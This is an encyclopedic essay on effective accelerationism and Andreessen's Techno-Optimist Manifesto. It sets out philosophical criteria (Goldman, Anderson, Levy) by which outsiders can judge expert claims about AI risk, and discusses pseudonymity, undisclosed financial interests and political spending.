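# Epistemic conduct of accelerationist and techno-optimist movements

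## Effective accelerationism and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its followers want technology, especially artificial intelligence, to develop as fast as possible with little regulation. It is one version of techno-optimism, the broader view that technology does far more good than harm, or would if people used it well. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a widely read statement of that view, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and named two of e/acc's founders among its "patron saints". Critics object both to what these people claim and to how they claim it: under pseudonyms, in jokes, with insults for opponents and often without much supporting argument.

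Suppose someone new to the debate over AI reads two opinions. An anonymous account that mostly posts memes says that only losers worry about an AI catastrophe. A long essay by a computer scientist also concludes that the fears are overblown, but gives reasons based on how current systems work and how slowly companies adopt them. The newcomer can follow the essay but can't really check it. Should the meme account make the newcomer trust the computer scientist less?

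### How e/acc began

The word "accelerationism" is older than e/acc. In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of staff and students at the University of Warwick. Land described capitalism as a force with its own momentum that would keep remaking society until machine intelligence overtook and eliminated humanity. The founders of e/acc kept the idea that capitalism has its own momentum but dropped most of the pessimism.

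The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) met early in the Covid pandemic on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), Nadia Asparouhova's sympathetic account in The New Atlantis, describes a handful of users talking late into the night about where the world was going. Many were engineers at large technology companies who found their employers timid, and they used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. In May 2022 four of them, writing as @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, published the newsletter that is the earliest known reference to e/acc. Jezos announced the movement on Twitter the same month, in a post he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost" (a deliberately unserious post). The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of effort into AI safety.

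In July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a longer statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which sets out the thinking behind the movement as a list of points. The *Notes* end by crediting "the original post" to someone called Swarthy, a name that matches none of the four usernames, so it is not entirely clear who started e/acc.

"Beff Jezos", a play on the name of Amazon's founder, is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian theoretical physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded the computing hardware company Extropic. Forbes published his identity in December 2023, against his will. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who admires him, presents e/acc as Verdon's cultural counterforce to people who spread distrust of technology. Verdon himself talks more about morale. In a 2023 Twitter Space, he said that engineers at big companies had learned to feel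 ashamed of their work, and that he thought, "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes." Bayeslord, the other founder mentioned most often, also writes under a pseudonym.

The idea spread through more of these audio sessions and through supporters adding "e/acc" to their Twitter names and profiles, where other supporters could spot it. Andreessen did this, as did Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. The reception elsewhere was mixed. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticizes the industry, called the founders "absolutely bonkers". The musician Grimes, who moves in the same circles as the founders and was willing to talk with them, objected to their conduct. She told them in March 2023 that they were frightening people and should think harder about how they expressed themselves.

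### What Andreessen wrote

Andreessen was already famous when e/acc appeared. He had co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, founded the browser company Netscape, and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in 2009. In June 2023 he published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World", and on 16 October he published the manifesto on the firm's website. The manifesto has about 5,200 words in fifteen sections, the first two titled "Lies" and "Truth". Most of its paragraphs are one or two sentences long, and many begin with "We believe".

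Andreessen's (2023) core argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is economic. He holds that everything good comes from growth, which has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. He considers free markets the best way to organize it, since prices carry information that no central planner could gather. Borrowing a term from Land, he calls the combination of markets and technology the "techno-capital machine" and argues that it creates an upward spiral of falling prices and rising demand. In his account, cheap energy and cheap intelligence would then reinforce each other until most goods cost almost nothing and the planet could hold 50 billion people.

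One of the manifesto's fifteen sections is mostly about AI. In it, Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder". No section is devoted to whether AI might cause a catastrophe. The phrase "existential risk" appears in a section titled "The Enemy", in a list of names under which he says a campaign against technology has operated. Fortune (2023) described the manifesto the next day as mainly a political and economic tract defending endless growth and libertarian capitalism. That seems right, so readers looking for the case against AI risk will find little of it there.

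The last section names 56 patron saints, including economists such as Adam Smith and Friedrich Hayek, the Futurist poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, Nick Land, and John Galt, a character in a novel. @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first and second. The list is alphabetical by first name and the @ sign sorts before letters, so their position, which writers on e/acc like to point out, may mean nothing. Their inclusion is more significant, because Andreessen was listing two pseudonymous Twitter users, one of whom had called the movement's launch a bit of a joke, alongside Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann.

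In the manifesto, Andreessen professes a belief in "accelerationism" but never uses the phrase "effective accelerationism". People who rejected Land's philosophy could still agree with much of it. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, published on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto with a couple of reservations. He then restated techno-optimism in his own terms, because Andreessen's version didn't quite match what he meant by the word.

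### Where e/acc and the manifesto differ

Andreessen's views overlap heavily with those of Jezos and bayeslord. They describe capitalism as a form of intelligence, and he describes the market economy the same way. All three think that people at the center of a complicated system know too little to steer it, and they draw the same conclusion about regulation. They want variety and competition instead of a plan.

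Andreessen disagrees with Jezos and bayeslord about what growth is for. Andreessen wants it for human beings. "All the machines work for us", he writes, and he insists that people will always be the masters of technology. The benefits he lists are higher wages, cheaper goods, cures for diseases, and more human beings to share them. Jezos and bayeslord start from physics. They argue that life and intelligence arose because the universe favors arrangements of matter that capture energy and use it up, and that a larger and smarter civilization does more of this. E/acc, they write, aims to follow the "will of the universe" and has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it doesn't matter to them whether future minds run on brains or on something else. They add that parts of the movement, including Verdon, consider themselves post-humanists, who expect consciousness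 to move into non-biological forms in order to reach the stars. They compare insisting on the human form to the old belief that the sun goes round the earth.

This difference matters for arguments about AI risk because "the fears are overblown" can mean either that AI is unlikely to replace humanity or that the replacement wouldn't be so bad, as long as what came next was intelligent and conscious. Andreessen could only mean the first, given what he says about mastery. A post-humanist might mean either one, or switch between them without noticing. The computer scientist in the example above means the first.

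Verdon has also asserted the first. Émile Torres, a philosopher and a severe critic of the movement, quotes him in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (2023) as giving an existential catastrophe from advanced AI a "zero or near zero probability". Yet Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis that both Jezos and Bayeslord have repeatedly said they support work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human welfare, though some of their followers talk dismissively of safety research. Bayeslord called alignment work "reliability engineering" and said it was valuable. The two positions are compatible, just as an aircraft engineer can think a crash very unlikely and still want people to inspect the wings. The founders object to letting fear determine how fast AI is developed.

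### From Twitter to Washington

According to the newsletter Ecstatic Integration, followers of e/acc celebrated Donald Trump's victory in the 2024 election and cheered a February 2025 speech in Paris in which Vice President JD Vance called for light regulation of AI. In September 2026, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) described the president's "accelerationist AI doctrine". The investor and podcast host David Sacks, who was Trump's chief AI adviser for a year, helped build that policy around removing regulation and treating China, rather than catastrophe, as the main danger. Sacks now co-chairs the president's science council, and Andreessen is a member of it. In May 2026, however, the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model worried White House officials enough that they considered reviewing the most advanced models before release. Sacks and industry leaders objected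 to the plan's 90-day period, and Trump weakened the plan.

Voters were harder to win over. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposes most regulation of AI. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that it entered three competitive races in the November 2026 general election and lost them all. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that it had reported no new donations in the third quarter, while committees that favor AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger over data centers. It is hard to tell how much the AI money mattered, since Gage notes that Democrats gained more than 40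 House seats, and a wave of that size would have defeated many candidates anyway. Some technology leaders are now planning a different strategy, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026).

The meaning of "accelerationist" has changed considerably since the newsletter of 2022. Basu uses the word for investors, executives and a president, and mentions neither Verdon nor Bayeslord. It would be a mistake to read the post-humanism of the *Notes* into a White House policy on chips and data centers, or to judge the *Notes* by an election result. Andreessen is the clearest link between the newsletter and the people Basu describes. His firm still promotes the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted an October 2023 podcast episode in which he and Horowitz discuss it.

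### Who speaks for the movement

E/acc has no membership list and no body that settles its doctrine. In September 2023 a Twitter user quoted in the newsletter Studio Dirt was already joking about having to name ten "forks" of e/acc, meaning variants that had split off. Verdon calls it a "meta philosophy". An informal Twitter poll of supporters on their politics split about evenly between left and right.

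This makes e/acc hard to praise or blame. Anyone can put "e/acc" in a profile and post something stupid, and no one has the authority to disown the post. Critics can therefore always find a terrible example, which defenders can always say doesn't count. Tying each charge to the *Notes*, the manifesto, Verdon, Bayeslord or Andreessen avoids this problem. A claim about "the movement" that can't be tied to a text or a person is probably about what people post on Twitter.

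In this dispute, AI risk means the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, up to and including human extinction. It does not cover lost jobs or biased software, which are serious but separate subjects. A technical skeptic is a researcher or scholar who doubts that risk, or doubts that it is near, and gives reasons based on how AI systems or their adoption work. The computer scientist in the example is one, but the meme account is not, because it offers no reasons. Verdon is a harder case, since he is a trained physicist and does give reasons, though they are mostly about thermodynamics and markets.

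Epistemic conduct is how a person or group forms, states, defends and corrects its claims. It includes answering a good objection, repeating a claim while ignoring a refutation of it, and calling opponents "doomers" or "decels" (short for decelerationists), as many accelerationists do. Name-calling is mainly a fault of manners, since a rude person may still reason well, but ignoring a refutation is a fault of reasoning even when done politely. People who fear AI catastrophe can commit both faults, and the same tests apply to them.

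Whether a claim about AI is true doesn't depend on who makes it or how they behave. The claim that the systems now being built will never be able to overpower humanity could be true even if an anonymous account posted it as a joke, and false even if a careful, courteous paper argued for it. People also often reach correct conclusions for bad reasons, such as loyalty, self-interest or a wish to agree with their friends. A reader who could check the arguments directly would have little need to consider anyone's conduct, but most readers can't, so they have to rely partly on how the people arguing behave.

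## How an outsider can judge experts by their conduct

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone who knows no medicine can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gave this puzzle its modern form, the novice/expert problem. Two apparent experts disagree, and a novice who can't judge their arguments has to decide which, if either, to trust.

The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind. Goldman thought novices could sometimes do better by looking for second-order evidence, which is evidence about the speakers instead of the subject. If you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while a stranger describes the passing traffic, you have no reason to doubt the descriptions. If you then open your eyes and see that the stranger is wearing a blindfold, the descriptions may still be true, but the stranger's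 word is no longer a reason to believe them.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can look at: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

Novices can seldom judge experts' arguments directly, because only other experts can tell whether most of the supporting claims are true. But they can watch how experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every piece of evidence the other brings up, and the other never manages to answer hers, Goldman counts this "dialectical superiority" as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that she knows more. He is warier of speed and smoothness, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have both without knowing much. Someone who only states a conclusion gives novices no evidence of this kind, but may still have a good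 argument. Experts often set out their reasons in journals or at conferences that novices never see, so it is worth looking for a longer version of the argument before dismissing a tweet.

Agreement looks like better evidence, and on social media readers see it constantly, as counts of likes and followers. Goldman shows when it is worthless. He uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. To take some invented numbers, say that an expert, X, accepts true claims of a certain kind 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. The ratio is 80/20, or 4, so learning that X believes a claim H should multiply the odds of H by four. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the ratio for the two together is

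(P(X | H) × P(Y | X, H)) ÷ (P(X | not-H) × P(Y | X, not-H))

Here P(X | H) is the probability that X believes H if H is true, and P(Y | X, H) is the probability that Y also believes H if H is true and X believes it. If Y copies everything X believes, Y's probability is 1 whether H is true or false, so the two values cancel and the ratio stays at 4. They also cancel if Y copies X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to do so whether H is true or false. If Y had investigated independently and were as reliable as X, the ratio would be 16.

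By this reasoning, a thousand accounts that repeat whatever @BasedBeffJezos posts provide no more evidence than Jezos alone, and the same goes for a thousand readers who repeat their favorite writer on AI doom. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. If Y is good at spotting reliable people, Y's decision to follow X is a reason to trust X more, even if Y never looks into H. But a reader who sees only a follower count doesn't know how the followers chose whom to follow.

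Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since the people who award a degree are certifying that the holder has mastered what they consider fundamental. A novice can often find out about an expert's interests more easily. He cites a 1999 analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers needn't have lied, because interests can distort sincere opinions too. A bias that a whole field shares is worse, since the novice can't use one expert to check another.

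Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of expertise. Hardly anyone today can assess the claim that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right probably knows something others don't. Outsiders can check predictions about what AI systems will be able to do by a given year in the same way. Predictions of catastrophe don't work this way, because a catastrophe would come too late to help anyone choose an expert, and a decade without one wouldn't settle what happens in the next.

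### Anderson's criteria

Goldman called his conclusion a cause for "neither elation nor gloom". Elizabeth Anderson (2011) is much more optimistic in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. She thinks democracy still makes sense when policy depends on science that voters can't follow, provided they can tell which scientists to trust. In the case of global warming, she considers this "easy for anyone of ordinary education with access to the Web".

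Anderson ranks speakers by expertise. Laypeople rank lowest, followed by people with science degrees in distant subjects and scientists with doctorates from other fields, then active researchers in the field, and finally the field's leaders. In judging honesty, she counts conflicts of interest, plagiarism, faked data and a habit of citing research that doesn't support the claim against a speaker. She also counts persistently misrepresenting opponents or falsely accusing them of dishonesty.

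Her remaining test of individual speakers is epistemic responsibility, or how they deal with other people who know the subject. Some evade accountability by avoiding peer review (checking by other specialists before publication), withholding their data for no good reason, or announcing findings to the press before showing them to colleagues.

Others commit what Anderson calls dialogic irrationality, which means repeating a claim after other experts have publicly rebutted it, without answering the rebuttal. In her example, someone who denies evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A paleontologist names a series of fossils running from a four-legged land animal to modern toothed whales, in which the hind legs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denier just repeats the claim. A listener can see that this doesn't answer the paleontologist without knowing any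 biology. If the denier had said instead that two of the animals were reptiles, the listener would have heard an answer but wouldn't have known whether it was a good one.

Anderson also counts it against speakers when they advance "crackpot theories" in other domains, such as the theory that HIV does not cause AIDS. She includes only theories that laypeople already know to be baseless, since they would struggle to recognize the rest. Finally, she counts voluntary association with crackpots, such as publishing their work or publishing in their venues. Agreeing with a crackpot about something does not count, because it is not something a person chooses to do.

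### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that laypeople would need much of the expertise they lack to apply criteria like these well. His objection is that both sides of a lasting dispute will appear to meet the criteria, not that the criteria are wrong.

Opponents of mainstream climate science often admit that most climate scientists disagree with them, and attribute this to groupthink. To judge that claim, a novice would have to know how much climate scientists should rely on one another. All scientists rely heavily on colleagues, and some papers have hundreds of authors, so reliance alone doesn't prove groupthink. Credentials don't help much either. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sided with the climate skeptics, and Robert Malone, who did early work on mRNA technology, attacked the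 COVID vaccines that use it. Critics accuse climate skeptics of having financial motives, and the skeptics say the same about scientists who depend on grants. Even a track record can be hard to assess. Deaths are among the easiest things to count, yet experts still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered the number of deaths.

Levy compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert in one field who judges a question in another. If a specialist in the evolution of viruses can't be relied on to say whether lockdowns did more good than harm, a novice who decides which of these experts is right is unlikely to do better. He thinks people actually extend the trust they already have. A Fox News viewer and a New York Times reader both go by an expert's title and institution, and assume that the outlet has chosen someone reliable. They follow the same steps but end up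 with different beliefs. Someone who first heard about AI risk from e/acc accounts, or from AI safety researchers, is probably in the same position.

A case from Ghana supports Levy. *Second-order assessment of scientific expert claims and sharing epistemic burdens* describes a dispute over trials of two Ebola vaccines. The country's Food and Drugs Authority approved the trials, but the Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a body of eminent professors, called one of them unsafe. Anderson's ladder was little use to the public because both sides had highly qualified people, who spoke as institutions and not as named scientists whom anyone could look up. Parliament suspended the trials and approved them five months later, but by then they had lost momentum, and they never took place.

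*How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (Time, 2025) recounts a counterexample. In 1999 the South African president Thabo Mbeki decided that pregnant women with HIV should not get the drug AZT, citing a large scientific literature on its dangers. Such papers did exist, but according to the sociologist Harry Collins, anyone who could search a medical database would have seen that most were out of date and that hardly any recent ones agreed. Levy could reply that the searcher was already trusting the database and the journals in it. That's true, but many people do trust them, and getting from there to the right answer about AZT is an achievement for someone with no medical training.

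So Levy is probably right about the disputes he is writing about, in which both sides are well prepared. He accepts that watching a debate lets a novice weed out people who barely know the subject or can't argue. A good deal of what people post about AI, in every camp, is weak enough for a novice to rule out this way. He also treats Anderson's test of responsibility as a version of dialectical superiority, and so never considers people who just repeat themselves. His best argument, that a polished debater always has a reply, doesn't apply when someone gave no reply.

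### What a reader can check in a post or a manifesto

A layperson can see whether a post or manifesto gives any reasons for its main claims, and can usually check a quotation from an opponent against the original. Checking for dialogic irrationality takes longer, because the reader has to find the claim, a public rebuttal of it and a later repetition, and then check that the author had probably seen the rebuttal and hadn't answered it elsewhere. These checks are tedious but don't require expertise.

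A single text is rarely enough to show dialogic irrationality, though. A manifesto full of unsupported claims is weak because it gives the reader no arguments, but its author has repeated a refuted claim only if someone had refuted it before publication. The charge also requires a particular person who had the chance to respond, so a movement isn't guilty just because it is large. If one e/acc account makes a claim, a critic answers it, and a different account makes the claim again the next day, the second person may well never have seen the answer.

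Readers can quickly look up an author's credentials and financial interests if the author uses a real name, as Andreessen does, but may find it impossible otherwise. Finding a financial interest shows only that it exists. As Levy says, judging how much it has biased someone takes a person who knows what an unbiased judgment would look like. Expertise is also needed to decide whether a technical rebuttal succeeds, or whether researchers agree because of the evidence or because they trained together.

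These tests are better at lowering trust than at raising it. Genuine experts and skilled propagandists can both answer an objection fluently, so a fluent answer is weak evidence of expertise. Someone who knows the subject is much less likely to respond to a specific objection by repeating the original claim, so repetition is a stronger reason to lower trust.

### Rudeness, carelessness and refusal to answer

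People who complain about the tone of the AI debate often confuse three faults: rudeness, insults that take the place of an answer, and insults that make a factual accusation. Rudeness isn't among Goldman's or Anderson's criteria. It would be evidence about reliability only if rude people were wrong about AI more often than polite ones, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. Some people are rude because they are right and tired of explaining it. The other two faults do matter. Calling someone a "doomer" is only unpleasant, but falsely saying that someone takes money to spread fear accuses them of dishonesty, which Anderson's criteria do cover.

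Carelessness about truth is more serious. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for statements that people make without caring whether they are true, according to Time. A careless speaker would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, so the statement has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gives the listener almost no evidence. The claim is no less likely than it was before the person spoke, but it needs support from someone else.

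Outsiders can sometimes spot carelessness. The philosopher Michel Croce, whom Time also discusses, looks for reasons that meet the standards of the field and for confidence that matches the quality of those reasons. A novice can't apply those standards well but can notice when a writer is equally certain about everything. A novice can also look up a number or a quotation. One wrong figure may be an honest mistake, but leaving it in place after a correction is stronger evidence of carelessness.

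Refusing to answer criticism is the hardest of these faults to interpret, because people have good reasons not to answer. Time cites the philosopher K. R. Harris, who notes that legitimate experts may refuse to engage with creationists or climate deniers, while charlatans make a show of courage and open-mindedness. Flat-earthers are often very good at rebuttals. We learn nothing about the quality of the research when a busy researcher ignores a hundred hostile replies.

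Repeating a claim without answering an objection is different from staying silent, because a person with time to repeat the claim could have used some of it to answer. Someone who repeats a claim regardless of objections would presumably do so even if it were false, so the repetition gives the listener no new evidence. If capable people with every reason to answer an objection have failed to do so for years, there may be no answer, which counts slightly against the claim itself. That inference fails as soon as anyone else, however obscure, gives a good answer.

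### Judging experts without a consensus

Anderson built her criteria around global warming, a subject on which experts largely agree. She tells laypeople to consider experts' expertise, honesty and responsibility, and to look for a consensus among trustworthy experts in surveys, reviews of the research and statements by scientific academies. She says they should accept a consensus even if a few scientists dissent, and suspend judgment until there is one. There is no such consensus on AI risk, and AI researchers disagree widely in surveys.

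This weakens several of her tests. The ladder of expertise presupposes a field, and it isn't clear which field AI risk belongs to. In the example of the newcomer, the computer scientist is an expert on how current systems work, but how slowly companies adopt them is a question for economists. Levy describes the same problem in the pandemic, when epidemiologists and economists could both claim to be the relevant experts on lockdowns. Peer review is also a poor test, because much of the argument about AI risk, on both sides, takes place in blog posts, newsletters and podcasts. Some people in each camp regard the other as cranks, so an outsider can apply the test for crackpot theories only to a person's beliefs about other subjects.

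Dialogic irrationality holds up better than the other criteria because a reader can recognize it without knowing what most experts think, by comparing what someone said before and after an objection. But finding it in one speaker doesn't show who is right, and Anderson still advises suspending judgment where experts are divided. Suspending judgment doesn't mean concluding that AI is safe. People who don't know whether something is safe usually hold off, unless waiting is also dangerous, as Andreessen says slowing AI down would be.

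## Pseudonyms and undisclosed interests

An anonymous post has no name on it, or a name its author will never use again. By contrast, one person keeps a pseudonym such as @BasedBeffJezos for years, and readers get to know it. People can also hide a financial interest while using their real names. For example, a doctor might praise a drug without mentioning that the manufacturer pays her.

Readers of an anonymous post can't look up the author's credentials, find out who pays them, or compare their earlier predictions with what happened. A stable pseudonym still hides credentials and interests, but it lets readers check the author's track record. Anyone could read Jezos's old posts to see what he had predicted and whether he had answered rebuttals. He also had a reputation to lose, although a pseudonymous writer with an embarrassing record can drop the name and start again. Pseudonyms make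 agreement harder to assess too, because two accounts that agree may belong to the same person or to two people at the same company.

Readers may not notice when a named author hides an interest, because they can still check the author's credentials and track record. A pseudonym makes it obvious that information is missing, since anyone who read a post by "Beff Jezos" could tell that they didn't know who wrote it.

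### The unmasking of Beff Jezos

On 1 December 2023 the Forbes reporter Emily Baker-White identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon. A voice comparison at the University of Colorado Denver supported the identification, and Verdon gave the magazine an interview. Santiago Cortés reports in *E/acc rising* that Verdon called himself "just a gentle Canadian" and said the persona's intensity was "what gets algorithmically amplified".

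Readers had not known about Jezos's background in physics, which would have made many of them trust him more. Fortune (2023) noted that, until the Forbes article, few people knew the account belonged to the founder of Extropic, an AI hardware start-up that was then keeping its work out of public view. Jezos was telling engineers that nothing should slow AI down while his company was building chips to run it.

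Extropic (2026) calls these chips thermodynamic sampling units. They use random fluctuations in ordinary transistors to draw samples from a probability distribution, which is useful for generative AI, and the company says they can cut energy use by orders of magnitude on some tasks. In July 2026 Extropic signed a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*, the letter is non-binding and the department would take a minority stake in return for the money. In Extropic's announcement, Verdon described the present as one of "exponential acceleration", with energy as the "binding constraint". This is a sales pitch, but it would also have fitted into the *Notes*. When Forbes named Verdon, his stake was more modest, since Extropic's first funding round raised $14.1 million.

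None of this shows that Verdon was insincere. He may well have founded the company because he already thought civilization should do far more computing, in which case his belief led to his financial interest. The same is probably true of many people who work at AI safety organizations. But someone with a company and investors has a lot to lose by changing their mind later, and readers would want to know that.

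Forbes said that naming him was in the public interest because his influence was growing. Fortune (2022) had made a similar case after BuzzFeed News named two pseudonymous founders of the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a lucrative collection of digital art tokens. It argued that wealth is power, and that business magazines already list very rich people who would often rather not be included.

Mike Solana, who runs the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, thought this reasoning absurd in Verdon's case. In *Thot Police*, he described Verdon as a man with an early-stage start-up, about 50,000 followers and very little power. He argued that the real targets were Andreessen and Garry Tan, and that the Forbes article was a warning to every anonymous poster near them that they could be next. He also accused Forbes of risking Verdon's job by hinting at a connection with white supremacy that nothing in his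 posts supported. More generally, he said that public dissent on subjects such as health and crime had become so risky that people with unpopular opinions needed pseudonyms to express them.

Solana has a point about power, though Andreessen had listed the Jezos account among his patron saints only six weeks before. The argument about jobs is weaker for Verdon than for an engineer at a large company, because he ran his own company, although nervous investors could have hurt him. Oddly, Solana mentions the start-up only to show how unimportant Verdon was. The start-up matters more than the number of followers to a reader deciding how much to trust Jezos on AI.

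Verdon could have dealt with most of that problem while keeping his pseudonym by writing in his profile that he ran an AI hardware company. Readers couldn't have verified this, but they would have had little reason to doubt it, since people rarely invent conflicts of interest. The disclosure might have helped someone identify him, which is a real drawback. Still, the strongest complaint is that he didn't disclose the company, and it would be just as strong if he had posted under his own name.

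The complaint is also out of date, because anyone who hears Verdon now can find out what he studied and what he sells. He has since talked at length under his own name, including with the podcaster Lex Fridman and in a debate with Connor Leahy, who fears an AI catastrophe. He was still giving long interviews in July 2026. Lonsdale introduced him in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* as both @BasedBeffJezos and the founder of Extropic.

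### The case for pseudonyms

According to TFTC's summary of the Fridman interview, Verdon called anonymity and pseudonyms "very crucial" to an efficient marketplace of ideas. The two usual reasons for this view are that readers who don't know an author's status have to judge the idea itself, and that people who would suffer for speaking openly can still speak.

The philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold developed the second reason in *Trustworthiness and Truth* (2014). She argued that holding people to account under their real names can do epistemic harm, even if it also discourages them from spreading falsehoods. The people who can punish a liar can also punish someone who says something true and unwelcome, so a real-name rule may stop true beliefs from spreading and keep errors from coming to light. Solana's historical example fits this argument well. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John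 Jay argued for the US Constitution under the name "Publius", and their opponents used pseudonyms too.

William Gosset, a chemist at the Guinness brewery in Dublin, showed that an idea can succeed without its author's name. He needed to draw conclusions from very small samples, such as a few batches of barley. Guinness did not let its employees publish under their own names, so he signed his 1908 paper on the problem "Student", and statisticians still call the result Student's t-distribution. Like Jezos's readers, Gosset's readers did not know the author's training, employer or commercial interest. This did no harm, because a statistician could check the mathematics, and R. A. Fisher later gave it a rigorous proof.

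But Gosset wrote for experts. Hiding an author's status helps readers who can judge the idea for themselves. Novices by definition can't, so they lose some of the little evidence they have when they don't know who is speaking. A pseudonymous derivation or piece of code can therefore be as good as a signed one, but a pseudonymous assurance that AI is under control is worth much less than one signed by someone with a relevant record. This objection weakens Frost-Arnold's argument less than the argument about status, because novices benefit when a frightened engineer can report a real problem. Many of e/acc's early followers were engineers at large companies and could fairly claim the protection of a pseudonym, though that protection is easier to justify for opinions about their employers than for advertising their own industry.

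Pseudonyms are just as common among people who worry about AI. Gwern Branwen, an influential essayist on the subject, has never published under a legal name. The psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex used the name Scott Alexander. He took the blog down in 2020 when he learned that The New York Times planned to print his surname, then revealed it himself the next year. He later co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, in which AI may destroy humanity. Solana cites Slate Star Codex as an earlier case of what happened to Verdon. Readers who admire Alexander's essays but dismiss Jezos for using a pseudonym apply a double standard, although they could consistently distinguish the two by the length of Alexander's essays or by Jezos's undisclosed company.

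### Andreessen Horowitz's open interest

Andreessen is open about his identity and his financial interests. His firm, a16z, publicizes its investments in AI companies. When it announced its $1.1 billion Machine Age Fund, it wrote that it was time to "accelerate the physical buildout of AI" and said it would invest in chips, memory, networking, data centers and robots, among other things. The firm had also invested in the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX bought, and in OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, which Stripe agreed to buy. Together the two deals were worth over $8 billion to the firm, according to The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza*.

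The political money is mostly disclosed too. Leading the Future wants national AI rules that override state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it half of their $50 million in 2025, NOTUS reported. The other half came in the first quarter of 2026, when they and their firm were its only donors, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By the end of March the main committee had raised $75.54 million. Nearly all the rest came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million between them, according to the donor table in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). So four people had given more than 99% of the money. By November the wider network had just over $20 million left, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Counting cryptocurrency as well as AI, the firm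 and its founders have put more than $115 million into federal politics, which Latin Times described as the largest known total of any donor bloc in the 2026 midterms.

Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an Intercept investigation that found the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Joe Lonsdale, Verdon's friendly interviewer, has a company that gave $250,000 to one of the network's affiliates, according to NOTUS. Listeners to his podcast may not know about the donation.

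### Does disclosure make an interest harmless?

Goldman's example of the cancer drug studies showed that money can be associated with very different conclusions. Disclosing the money doesn't remove the bias, but it changes how much a reader should believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disinterested expert calls AI safe 80% of the time if it is safe and 20% of the time if it is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a reader who began at even odds should end up 80% confident that AI is safe. Now suppose an investor in AI calls it safe 95% of the time if it is safe and 76% of the time if it is dangerous. The ratio is only 1.25, so the same reader should end up about 56% confident. A reader who doesn't know about the investment will treat the investor as disinterested and end up 80% confident.

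Disclosing an interest helps only if readers discount the claims by roughly the right amount, and there is evidence that they don't. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When the experimenters disclosed this, the advisers exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Estimating the value of coins is very different from judging claims about AI policy, but the study is a good reason not to assume that disclosure is enough to correct for a conflict of interest.

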